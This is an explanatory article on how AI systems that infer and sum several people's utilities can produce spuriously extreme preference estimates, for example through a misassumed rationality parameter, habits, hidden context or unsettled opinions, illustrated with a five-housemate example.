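# Spurious extreme utilities from noisy or misspecified preference inference

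## Adding up utilities that an AI has inferred

Preference inference means estimating what people want from what they choose. An AI system that serves one person can act on such an estimate directly, but a system that serves several people must also handle their often conflicting preferences. One common proposal is to express each person's preferences as numbers, or utilities, and choose the option with the highest total. The result then depends on how strongly each person seems to care as well as on who prefers what, and strength of preference is hard to infer from behaviour. If the system badly overestimates it for one person, that estimate can outweigh all the others combined. Such an estimate is a *spurious extreme utility*, an inferred preference that is far stronger than the person's true one because of an error in the inference rather than a false report.

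### One assistant, several people

Most research on learning what people want assumes a single person. The standard model is the *assistance game*, in which a human and an assistant share a payoff that only the human knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents a recent version with many rounds. In each round, the human acts on a private preference, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. This shared reward gives the human an incentive to reveal the preference.

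*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game from one human to N humans, the "principals" on whose behalf the robot acts. Each human has a reward function that the robot does not know, and a social welfare function combines the N rewards into the single quantity that the robot tries to maximise. The usual choice is the sum, but a designer who cares most about the worst-off person could use the smallest reward instead. In one simple version, the robot watches each person act, infers a separate reward function for each, and plans to maximise the sum of the inferred rewards, called the *summed objective*.

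This procedure doesn't check each estimate before adding it to the sum. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot whose inference yields a probability distribution, instead of one best guess, should maximise expected welfare. This is sound advice if the distribution is accurate. But when welfare is a sum of utilities, expected welfare is the sum of each person's average estimated utility, so an estimate of "+3, give or take 5" counts as much as a firm +3.

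Research on language models now covers the several-person setting too. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats an agent that answers to several users at once, each with their own utility function, as a coordinator that has to arbitrate between them.

A developer could pool everyone's choices and fit one set of utilities to them, which is mostly what happens when developers train language models on human feedback. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) showed that pooling can give too little weight to a minority's strong preferences. Call the difference between the utilities a person assigns to two options the *utility gap*, and its size the person's *intensity* on that choice. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer one answer by a gap of 1, while 30 percent prefer the other by a much larger gap. The pooled estimate favours the majority's answer however large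 the minority's gap is, because even a user who always makes the same choice adds only a limited number of choices to the data. Estimating each person's utilities separately lets a strong minority preference affect the result, but it also lets a misread preference affect it.

### Why a sum

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his aggregation theorem with three conditions:

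- Each individual's preferences over lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) obey expected utility theory. That is, one can attach numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average.
- The overall ranking, the one a planner would use, obeys the same theory.
- If every person finds gamble X at least as good as gamble Y, so does the planner; and if at least one of them strictly prefers X, the planner does too.

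It follows that the planner's utility for an outcome x can take the form

W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and the weights w are fixed positive numbers.

The planner must be indifferent between any two gambles that every individual finds equally good, so the planner's utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. The planner and the individuals also all evaluate a gamble by averaging over its outcomes, so the planner's utility must be a linear function of that list, which rules out squared terms or a bonus for the worst-off. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) recounts, and later authors supplied various replacements. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a planner who violates the unanimity condition only slightly still has a utility close to a weighted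 sum of the individual utilities.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers who want systems to follow aggregate preferences usually appeal to this theorem. They themselves reject preference aggregation as the goal, and they note that the theorem requires everyone to hold the same beliefs about what is likely.

The theorem leaves the weights open, and when people disagree, the result depends largely on those weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, since a decision-maker who was equally likely to turn out to be any of the people would have no reason to favour one. But expected utility theory fixes a person's utilities only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying them all by a positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. If one person's utilities are multiplied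 by ten, "equal" weights favour that person tenfold. Greaves concludes that without some standard for comparing people the sum is "not even well-defined". *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) makes the comparisons between people through the weights, which is equivalent to choosing units, since multiplying a person's weight by ten has the same effect on the sum as multiplying their utilities by ten.

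A designer cannot avoid the decision by using only rankings, either. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, a rule that uses only rankings and makes no comparisons between people cannot respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid having a dictator all at once.

### From choices to numbers

To get a utility out of a choice, an AI needs a model of how people choose. The most common one is *Boltzmann-rational choice*. In the form that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give, the probability of choosing option c is proportional to the exponential of its (expected) utility:

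P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the person picks at random; as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best option. With only two options the formula reduces to the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(A) − U(B)]))

This is the logistic function of β times the utility gap. With β = 1, a person with a gap of 0.5 picks the preferred option about 62 percent of the time. A gap of 1 raises that to 73 percent and a gap of 2 to 88 percent. An AI infers the gap by running the formula backwards from how often the person picked A. It usually uses the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, meaning the utilities under which the observed choices are most probable.

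This formula uses only the difference between the two utilities, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the prediction. It also multiplies that difference by β, so a gap of 2 with β = 1 predicts the same 88 percent as a gap of 1 with β = 2. A million answers from the same person would give a precise estimate of the product but still wouldn't separate β from the gap. Choices therefore determine each person's utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit for that person, as in expected utility theory.

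An AI that infers utilities from people's choices can learn how strong their preferences are only from their mistakes. Someone who never errs always picks their favourite, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. Fickinger and colleagues proved a version of this for a robot that watches people choose for a while and then commits to one option. The robot ends up with the right option when it watches a single error-free human. When it watches several, its losses can keep growing in proportion to time, because knowing everyone's favourite is not enough to find the option with the highest total utility.

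### Whose unit?

The lack of a fixed zero point doesn't affect how options rank by total utility, because adding a constant to one person's utilities changes every option's total by the same amount. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, makes this point and stresses that different people's utilities can be added only if they are all in the same units. In his example, he has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. He has to compare how much each friend would gain, but he doesn't need to know which friend is happier in general.

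Choices do not supply a unit of utility, so the analyst must, usually through a convention that is easy to miss because it is built into the choice model. Aouad and colleagues give every user the same amount of random noise and a shared "outside option" that everyone values at zero. The shared noise amounts to setting β = 1 for everybody, so one unit of utility is the gap at which any person picks the preferred option 73 percent of the time. This convention is at least workable, and it somewhat resembles the economist Francis Edgeworth's older idea of measuring happiness in just perceivable increments, which Ng uses in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to defend comparisons between people. However, it makes someone who merely chooses carefully look like someone who cares a great deal.

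Other conventions fix the unit through the range of a person's utilities. For part of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over all the options. Asking everybody to rate the options from 0 to 100 is not enough, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) explain in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, a study of how people rate machine-written text. Raters may use different stretches of the scale, so the average leans toward whoever uses larger magnitudes. Building on a result of Craig Boutilier's, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also require that all raters agree on the best and worst outcomes and give those the same two numbers. That may be feasible for translation, but it isn't for stories or most things people argue about.

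R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seemed to be no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. The most general treatment of the problem, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026), constructs one. It is an abstract good that works like money in simple economic models, in that t more units of it raise every person's utility by exactly t. Utilities are comparable when a common good of this kind exists, but several may exist. Harsanyi's sum, "relative utilitarianism" (which stretches everyone's utilities to the same range) and the Nash welfare function (which multiplies people's gains) are all sums of comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. Different units will generally rank the options differently, and Caradonna and Raines leave the choice of unit to outside economic or moral considerations.

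So any AI that adds inferred utilities relies on a convention about units that it could not have learned from its data. This is a weakness of the approach, but it is a separate problem from misreading someone's preferences, which can happen even when everyone has agreed on the unit.

### Five housemates

An AI system that manages a house shared by five people has to choose between two rules. Rule A keeps the house quiet after ten, and rule B keeps the common room open late. Suppose the housemates have settled on a common unit of utility. Ana prefers A, and her true gap (her utility for A minus her utility for B) is +1. The other four mildly prefer B, each with a true gap of −0.5. The true gaps sum to 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, so B is the right rule. Its *margin*, the amount by which the best option leads the next best in total true utility, is 1.

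(The unit matters even here. If the housemates had agreed to score everyone's better option 1 and worse option 0, the sum would be 1 − 4 = −3. With two options that convention is simply a majority vote, and intensity drops out altogether.)

If the system infers the gaps and gets the other four exactly right, A wins when the estimate for Ana exceeds +2. Under a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, this happens if the system infers that Ana chooses quiet more than 88% of the time rather than 73%.

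If the AI estimates the utility at +3, the inferred sum is +1 and the house goes quiet at ten. Whether this is a mistake depends on what produced the +3, which the sum doesn't show.

Ana may really care that much. Perhaps she starts work at five in the morning and is close to losing her job. In that case, her true gap is +3, the true sum is +1, and A is the right rule. The main reason to add utilities instead of counting how many people prefer each rule is that one person's serious need can outweigh four mild preferences. A method that shrank every large number would be unfair to her.

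Ana may also exaggerate. Her true gap is +1, but she knows that the system learns from what she does, so she pretends to hate noise. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied such strategic behaviour in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, the second paper that year with that main title. For a widely used family of learning methods, they gave an algorithm that quickly computes the best way for a person to mislead the system. In practice, this means exaggerating how much one likes or dislikes something. Their remedy is to learn from behaviour that has consequences of its own. If Ana has to give up evenings in the common room that she would have enjoyed, she loses something by exaggerating. Once such consequences weigh enough, everyone does best by behaving honestly.

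Only the remaining case is a spurious extreme utility. Ana's true gap is +1 and she behaves exactly as a person with a gap of +1 would, but the system infers +3. It may have the wrong β for her or the wrong model of how she chooses, or it may have seen too few of her choices. Better incentives would not correct this error, because Ana is already honest and the fault is in the inference. Harsanyi expected human judges to make errors like this, especially when assessing people from a very different cultural and social background, but he did not think the errors made the comparisons meaningless.

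## Reading consistent choices as strong preferences

The simplest way for the AI to arrive at a false +3 for Ana is to use the wrong β. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of how many times someone picks A for each time they pick B) equal β times the utility gap. An AI that has watched enough choices knows the log-odds well. To turn them into a gap it must divide by β, which it doesn't know, so it divides by the value it has assumed:

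inferred gap = true gap × (true β / assumed β)

Economists who model travel and shopping have known about the problem for decades. They call β the *scale* and often say that a model "sets the scale to 1". Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this is another way of saying the data determine only the product of β and the utilities. AI developers usually make the same assumption without mentioning it. The standard formula for learning a reward from human comparisons, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contains no β, which amounts to assuming β = 1 for everyone who supplied a comparison.

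### A careful housemate

Suppose Ana's true gap is still +1, but her β is 3 while the other four have β = 1, because she reads every question twice and rarely presses the wrong button. The AI assumes β = 1 for all five. Ana picks quiet 95 percent of the time (the logistic function of 3 × 1 is 0.95), so the AI infers a gap of +3. The others pick the open common room 62 percent of the time, and the AI correctly infers −0.5 for each of them. The inferred sum is 3 − 2 = +1, so rule A wins, although B leads by 1 in the true sum.

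The reverse error makes people who care look indifferent. Suppose Ana has the early shift and a true gap of +3, but she answers on her phone at the end of a long day, with β = 0.1. She then picks quiet only 57 percent of the time. The AI infers a gap of +0.3 and a sum of −1.7, so it opens the common room even though A is the right rule.

With the other four at −0.5 each and an assumed β of 1 for everyone, the cases compare as follows:

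| Ana's true gap | Ana's true β | How often she picks A | Inferred gap | Inferred sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 73% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | 3 | 95% | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| +3 | 1 | 95% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | 0.1 | 57% | +0.3 | −1.7 | +1 |

A careful Ana with a gap of +1 behaves exactly like an ordinary Ana with a gap of +3, but the right rule is B for the careful Ana and A for the ordinary one.

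When the AI adds up people's gaps, inflating a gap is more dangerous than shrinking it. If the AI underestimates a distracted person's gap, the sum is off by at most that person's true gap, because the inferred gap can't shrink past zero. The error from inflating a gap has no such limit. With β = 6, Ana's gap of +1 would look like +6, enough to outweigh eleven people with gaps of −0.5.

Changing the assumed β doesn't help if the AI still uses the same value for everyone. The inferred sum is the sum of each person's true β times their true gap, divided by the assumed β. The assumed β therefore scales every gap equally and never changes which option wins. If the AI assumed β = 3 for all five housemates, it would infer Ana's gap correctly as +1, shrink the others' gaps to −0.17 each, and still choose A. In effect, it maximises a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, with each person's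 true β as their weight, which gives extra influence to people who are alert, unhurried and good with the interface.

If the unit itself were based on how reliably people choose, as it is for Aouad and colleagues, Ana's gap would be +3 by definition and the AI would have made no mistake. But the housemates settled on a common unit by other means, and it's hard to see why they would accept one that gives someone's preferences more weight after a good night's sleep.

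β can also vary between questions that the same person answers. Choosing between quiet hours and a late common room is easy, while choosing between two complicated cleaning rotas is not, and a person may answer the question about rotas almost at random while caring a lot about the outcome. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) objects on these grounds to the usual view that erratic choice reveals a small utility gap. It develops a test for pooled data that doesn't fit a single utility scale, to show whether the cause is hard comparisons, differences between people's preferences, or both. In both cases it examines, differences between people explain the misfit well on their own. This is some reason not to blame hard comparisons too quickly, though a result about pooled choices can't show how steady any one housemate's β is.

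### Guessing too low and guessing too high

A low guess for β inflated Ana's gap, yet reward-learning researchers advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. Their advice is meant to prevent a different mistake. Which of the two mistakes can happen depends on whether the AI is free to choose the size of the utilities.

If the AI has to infer the size of the utility gap, a low β makes it infer a large one, because only a large gap would explain why such an unreliable person chose so consistently. If the size is fixed in advance, the AI only has to infer which utilities are right, and β controls how much it trusts each choice. Suppose the AI knows that Ana's gap is either +1 or −1 and considers both equally likely. Ana then presses the wrong button and picks B. With an assumed β of 1, the AI concludes that −1 is 2.7 times as likely as +1. With an assumed β of 10, it concludes that −1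 is about 22,000 times as likely. A β that is too high therefore makes the AI overconfident and leads it to treat slips as strong evidence.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this overconfidence in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They simulated people who wanted a robot to cross a grid of tiles in four colours, each with a reward that the robot had to learn. These people could demonstrate a route, choose between two routes, or stop the robot partway, and their choices were Boltzmann-rational with various values of β. After five pieces of feedback, the robot planned the best route for the average of the reward functions it still considered possible. The researchers then measured how much true reward it had missed.

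One experiment compared a robot that assumed β = 1 with one that had fitted β beforehand and one that knew the true value. When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the robot that assumed it did significantly worse, while the one that had fitted β did about as well as the one that knew the true value. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming it did little harm.

Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this asymmetry:

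- If the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes, so a low guess costs nothing.
- The robot becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. At β = 0 it learns nothing from a choice, and as β goes to infinity it discards every reward function under which that choice was not the best one.
- If the person picks an inferior option, the probability that the robot gives to this choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For an option that is worse by 1, that probability is at most 0.37 at β = 1 and at most 0.007 at β = 5.

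The proof of the first proposition omits the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim can fail when the denominator is included. Suppose the true rewards are 0.6 for red tiles and 0.8 for blue ones, and an error-free person picks a route with one extra red tile over an otherwise identical route. Among reward functions of the same overall size, the one that makes this choice most probable assigns 1 to red and 0 to blue, rather than the true values. The case for guessing low depends on the other two propositions and the simulations.

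A small user study supports the same conclusion. Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which they could see on the screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the agent keep sliding whenever the player failed to press a key. For each reward function, they fitted β on the other four. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot also used β to decide which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials come from only seven people, so the p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

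These experiments don't show whether the advice to err low applies to an AI that adds up utilities. Each reward function is a list of four numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the robot can be wrong about which colours a person likes, but it can't conclude that the person likes everything three times as much as they do. An error of that kind tipped the vote in the house. The measure of success also wouldn't detect it, since multiplying all of one person's rewards by ten doesn't change the best route for that person.

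In an appendix, a robot that assumed too low a β chose routes as good as before, but the rewards it inferred were further from the true ones, an error this measure misses. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Averaging probably contributes too, because a robot with a low β remains unsure which way a person leans, and averaging over many opposing possibilities gives rewards close to zero. A low guess makes preferences look too weak in that setup, but too strong in the house. Getting the strength of preferences wrong in either direction hardly matters when the robot serves one person, but it can decide the outcome when preferences are summed across people.

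The advice therefore doesn't apply here. If the AI guesses the same β for everyone and has many choices to learn from, a low guess has no effect because it cancels out. If the AI uses a separate β for each person, halving the guess for one person doubles that person's weight.

### Letting β differ between people

An AI could try to estimate a β for each person along with their utilities. Economists call such differences between people *scale heterogeneity*. The best-known model of it is the generalised multinomial logit, which Fiebig and colleagues turned into a working method in 2010. In the simpler version that Hess and Rose describe, person n responds to attribute k of an option (its price, say, or its noise level) with strength

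βₙ × (μₖ + σₖηₙₖ)

where μₖ is the average taste for the attribute, ηₙₖ is person n's random deviation from it, and σₖ sets the typical size of such deviations. The multiplier βₙ varies from person to person with an average of 1.

The model separates β from taste by comparing a person's responses across attributes. A person with a high β responds more strongly to all of them. Most applications assume that a person's deviations on different attributes are unrelated, so if people who respond strongly to price also respond strongly to noise, the model treats this as an effect of β.

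That assumption is strong, because with K attributes there are K(K − 1)/2 correlations that could each have their own cause. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) shows that the usual version of the model replaces them all with a single number, which then reflects every reason tastes might rise and fall together. For instance, buyers of household appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, which may have nothing to do with how carefully they choose. In a shared house, someone who is home all day may care more than the others about noise, heating and cleaning. In the model, this would show up as careful answering. If the AI then divided by its estimated β, it would shrink that person's preferences towards the average, although a sum should take strong preferences like these into account.

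Hess and Rose demonstrate the ambiguity on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who traded travel time against travel cost. In one model, each person had a separate β, and tastes for time and money were unrelated. The estimated differences in β were large and highly significant. A second model had no separate β but allowed the two tastes to vary together, and it fitted the data equally well (log-likelihood of −9,326.7, against −9,326.5 for the first). The choices are equally compatible with a population whose members differ greatly in reliability and with one in which people who mind delays also tend to mind paying. Hess and Rose suggest remedies such as tying β to observable facts about the person or the setting, or measuring separately how engaged each respondent was.

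Recent work on language models has tried the first of these. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, treat the reliability of people who compare chatbot answers as a function of their age, education, location and other traits, and give all of them the same underlying reward. This shared reward is what separates reliability from preference. If everybody wants the same thing equally strongly, anyone who picks the higher-scoring answer more often must be more reliable. (The researchers also have to fix one part of the reliability function in advance, because otherwise they could double everyone's reliability, halve the reward and predict the same choices.)

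When the model was applied to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, estimated reliability rose with age. Relative to the baseline group, the coefficient was 0.19 for people aged 35 to 44 and 0.28 (confidence interval 0.277 to 0.289) for people aged 55 to 64.

These narrow intervals depend on the assumption that everyone shares the same reward. People of sixty may care more about the difference between a good answer and a bad one, in which case the coefficient measures intensity. Younger people may also want different answers, and the model would record their disagreement as unreliability. Liu and colleagues describe behaviour with a zero or negative reliability value as non-expert or even adversarial, but a sincere person with unusual tastes could produce it too. An AI that adds up personal utilities can't assume a shared reward, because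 it is trying to measure how people's utilities differ.

*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) gives each group of people who share a set of values its own reward function and its own "temperature", which divides the reward gap and so plays the role of 1/β. Doubling both a group's reward gaps and its temperature would leave its predicted choices unchanged. Only the design of the shared network and a penalty on the numbers that represent each group separate reward scale from temperature, and neither is evidence about how much anybody cares. This ambiguity doesn't prevent the model from predicting each group's judgments with accurate probabilities, but it would matter if someone added up the groups' fitted rewards.

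Another approach uses information besides the choices. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a *heteroskedastic* Bradley-Terry model, in which the amount of noise varies, here from one language-model prompt to another. The probability of choosing one response over another is the logistic function of the reward gap divided by the prompt's noise scale, which is again 1/β. The choices alone determine only that ratio, so the researchers also use the annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred the winning response, converting each rating into a margin of known size in reward units.

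Their objective subtracts the margin from the reward gap before dividing by the noise scale, and they prove that known margins determine that scale exactly when no set of rewards can reproduce all the margins. Take three responses X, Y and Z. If the margins are 1 for X over Y, 1 for Y over Z and 2 for X over Z, the first two add up to the third, as reward gaps do. A change in the rewards can then offset any change in the noise scale, so the scale remains unknown. If the margin for X over Z is 1 instead, no set of rewards can reproduce all three margins, and the scale is determined.

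The theorem assumes that the score inside the logistic function is known, but real data contain only choices and ratings. Most prompts in the training data also have only one pair of responses, too few for the theorem to apply. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit one function for all prompts, and they don't claim that it recovers the true noise. The fitted scale may reflect uncertain annotators, unclear tasks or errors in the auxiliary models used to estimate it. With a reward model as the judge, one version of the method beat direct preference optimization, a standard way to train a language model on comparisons, in 68 percent of cases on one test. This result is a good reason to use the method for training, but it doesn't show that the scale measures noise. The conversion from ratings to reward units is also an assumption. If "much better" means more to one person than to another, the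 conversion introduces error into the estimates.

### Measuring β where the reward is known

The AI could separate β from utility if it knew the true size of even one utility gap, which a calibration task provides. The researcher tells the person what to aim for, watches how reliably they achieve it, and solves for β. If Ana plays a game in which one option earns a point more than the other, and she picks the better option 95 percent of the time, her β is about 3. The AI then divides the log-odds of her choices about the house by 3 and gets a gap of +1. The inferred sum returns to −1, so the common room stays open.

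Ghosal and colleagues fitted β in this way, with four known reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each. In simulation, the fitted values were off by about 0.05 on average. But the simulated people kept the same β throughout, and the real participants did the same kind of task on the same grid in both phases. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes one can "incept" a reward into somebody's head, and they leave open how best to estimate β when that isn't possible.

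Their own user study shows why a β calibrated in one setting may not hold in another. The same seven people were nearly perfect when comparing routes but much less reliable when steering under time pressure, so β evidently depends on the task and the interface as well as the person. A value calibrated on a points game in a quiet session may be far too high for choices Ana makes at midnight while her housemate plays music.

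The game also shows her what counts as better, so it measures how accurately she follows a known goal. At home she has to work out what she wants, and someone who is quick and exact with points may still be unsure what they want.

The units are also a problem, because the game gives a β per point and the AI needs a β per unit of utility. To convert between them, it has to know how many points correspond to one unit of utility for each housemate separately. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this problem because their calibration rewards and the rewards they later infer are on the same scale. For the housemates, the conversion requires the comparison between people that calibration seemed to avoid.

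The calibration accuracy needed depends on the margin. If the AI estimates β correctly for the other four housemates, it wrongly chooses A whenever it estimates Ana's β at less than half its true value. If it instead overestimates the other four's β by half, so that each gap of −0.5 looks like −0.33, it wrongly chooses A even if it underestimates Ana's β by only a little more than a quarter.

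## Choice models that misdescribe the person

Calibrating β works only if the person chooses as the Boltzmann formula describes, picking the worse option less often as the difference in utility grows. People also act from habit, give too little weight to the future, change with their circumstances and answer questions they have no opinion on. So an AI can have the right β for Ana, perhaps from the points game, and still misjudge how much she cares about an outcome.

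### Habits and rules

Suppose Ana's true gap is +1, but years ago she decided always to keep quiet after ten, and she no longer weighs the options each evening. She picks quiet 99 times out of 100 and picks the other option once by mistake. With β = 1, the AI infers a gap of +4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) and a sum of +2.6, so it favors rule A. If she never made a mistake, there would be no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because a larger gap would always make her choices slightly more probable.

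Habit therefore tends to inflate the inferred intensity of her preference, by an amount that depends on how consistently she presses the button. She would press the same button just as often if her true utility gap were +0.2. Assuming a β of 4.6 would give the right answer for a gap of +1, but if she follows a rule about the dishes equally strictly and her gap there is only 0.2, the AI would need a β of 23 for the dishes.

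Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that, in a simple two-option case, the frequency of a Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes reveals the exact size of the utility gap between the options. Ana's mistakes don't depend on the gap, so they are no more informative than the choices of someone who never errs. But the AI interprets her as Boltzmann-rational, so it treats her mistakes as evidence of the gap's size.

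Her strict habit shows which option she favours but almost nothing about how strongly she favours it. She may have adopted the rule because sleep matters enormously to her, so the habit isn't evidence of indifference either.

### Ignoring later consequences

A short-sighted person gives too much weight to what happens soon. Ben is one of the four housemates with a true gap of −0.5. A late evening in the common room is worth 3.5 to him tonight, and being tired tomorrow is worth −3. He forgets about tomorrow when he chooses, so he acts on a gap of −3.5, and an AI that assumes he has considered everything infers that gap. If Ana has the early shift and a true gap of +3, the true sum is 3 − 2 = +1 and rule A is right, but the inferred sum is 3 − 1.5 − 3.5 = −2, so the AI opens the common room.

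The AI will instead underestimate how much quiet matters to Ana if she is short-sighted too and her reasons for wanting it mostly concern the next morning. In a similar example from Chan and colleagues, a simulated person on a grid with two rewards looks no more than four steps ahead and walks to the only reward within that range. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice concludes that the other reward can't be much larger, since otherwise the person would have gone there.

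Their main experiment covers a wider range of biases. They start from the Bellman equation, the standard formula that values a situation by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and change one part of it at a time. This gives eight kinds of imperfect planner:

- one that chooses with Boltzmann noise;
- one that overestimates its control over chance events;
- one that is too optimistic or too pessimistic;
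- one that feels losses and gains unequally, with less and less sensitivity to larger amounts;
- one that judges an experience by its best moment;
- three that are short-sighted in different ways (steep discounting, a fixed horizon and hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then flattens).

Chan and colleagues ran these planners in 20 small random environments and let a robot infer which of 64 reward functions each planner had. They scored the robot by the log probability it gave to the true reward function.

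Irrationality did little harm when the robot knew the bias. With every bias except the unequal treatment of gains and losses, the robot learned more in at least one setting than it did from a perfect planner, because biased behaviour varied more with the rewards. When the robot instead assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 for everyone, that error mattered much more than which bias the person had. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

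A rough description of the bias was often enough. A robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise, and so did a robot that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness for a short-sighted person. These results are encouraging, but the people were simulated and each had exactly one bias. The score also doesn't distinguish overestimated rewards from underestimated ones, a difference that matters most when rewards are summed.

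### Circumstances the AI does not see

Suppose Ana works an early shift on half of all days. Her gap is +6 on evenings before a shift and 0 on other evenings. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, as the AI assumes, but the AI doesn't know her timetable. She picks quiet 99.8 percent of the time before a shift and 50 percent of the time otherwise, or 75 percent overall. The AI therefore infers a gap of +1.1, when her average gap is +3, and a sum of −0.9, when the true sum is +1.

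Making her shifts harder wouldn't change the result. She already picks quiet almost every time on those evenings, so the inferred gap never exceeds 1.1. Pooled data give too little weight to a strong minority for the same reason.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a circumstance *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's answers but isn't an input to the model that learns from them. They prove that when there is hidden context and the data cover all pairs equally, a standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option wins against the others. Winning by a lot counts no more than winning by a little, so very high and very low utilities lose much of their weight.

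In one of their simulations, each option has a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are always worth their number, while options above 0.8 are equally likely to be worth twice their number or nothing. An option numbered 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but it has the same Borda count as an option that is always worth 0.4.

This flattening gives an AI that adds up utilities some protection against a runaway estimate. As long as the AI has the right β and many answers, the inferred gap lies between the person's smallest and largest real gaps. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, though their main example is of harmful flattening, in which a chatbot stops mentioning a grant that matters greatly to a minority of poorer students.

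The protection fails if the hidden circumstance is the only reason the answers vary. Suppose Ana never errs, slightly prefers quiet in 19 moods out of 20 and slightly prefers the open room in the other. She picks quiet 95 percent of the time, and the AI infers a gap of +3 even though her preference is never strong. A biased sample also distorts the estimate. If the AI asks only on evenings before a shift, it will infer +6, twice her average.

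### Answers without a settled view

So far Ana has had a true gap for the AI to misread, but on some questions she may not have one. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews six decades of research on this possibility. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same survey question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion (a *non-attitude*). Later psychologists found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90 percent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 percent mortality rate.

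If the AI varies its wording at random, these answers roughly cancel and the inferred gap is close to zero, but they don't cancel if it always uses the same wording. Ana might say yes 95 percent of the time to "Should people be able to sleep after ten?" and equally often to "Should people be able to use their own common room?" The AI infers +3 if it asks only the first question and −3 if it asks only the second, and either number measures the effect of the wording.

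Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two datasets, PRISM, where people rate chatbot conversations from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful requests are on the same scale. They matched similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings were inconsistent (20 percent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). The PluriHarms figure overstates inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that could justify different ratings.

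The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled preference. These labels are judgments about what the person could plausibly have thought. The cases also don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency.

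In PluriHarms, three pairs of requests differed only in wording. Among 281 pairs of ratings for them, 16.7 percent were more than 30 points apart. For two of the request pairs, the average ratings differed by only 0 and 1.1 points, so individual swings cancelled out over roughly 90 to 100 people. The third pair was two phrasings of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the averages were 80 and 65. The wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction for this pair, so more raters wouldn't have removed the difference.

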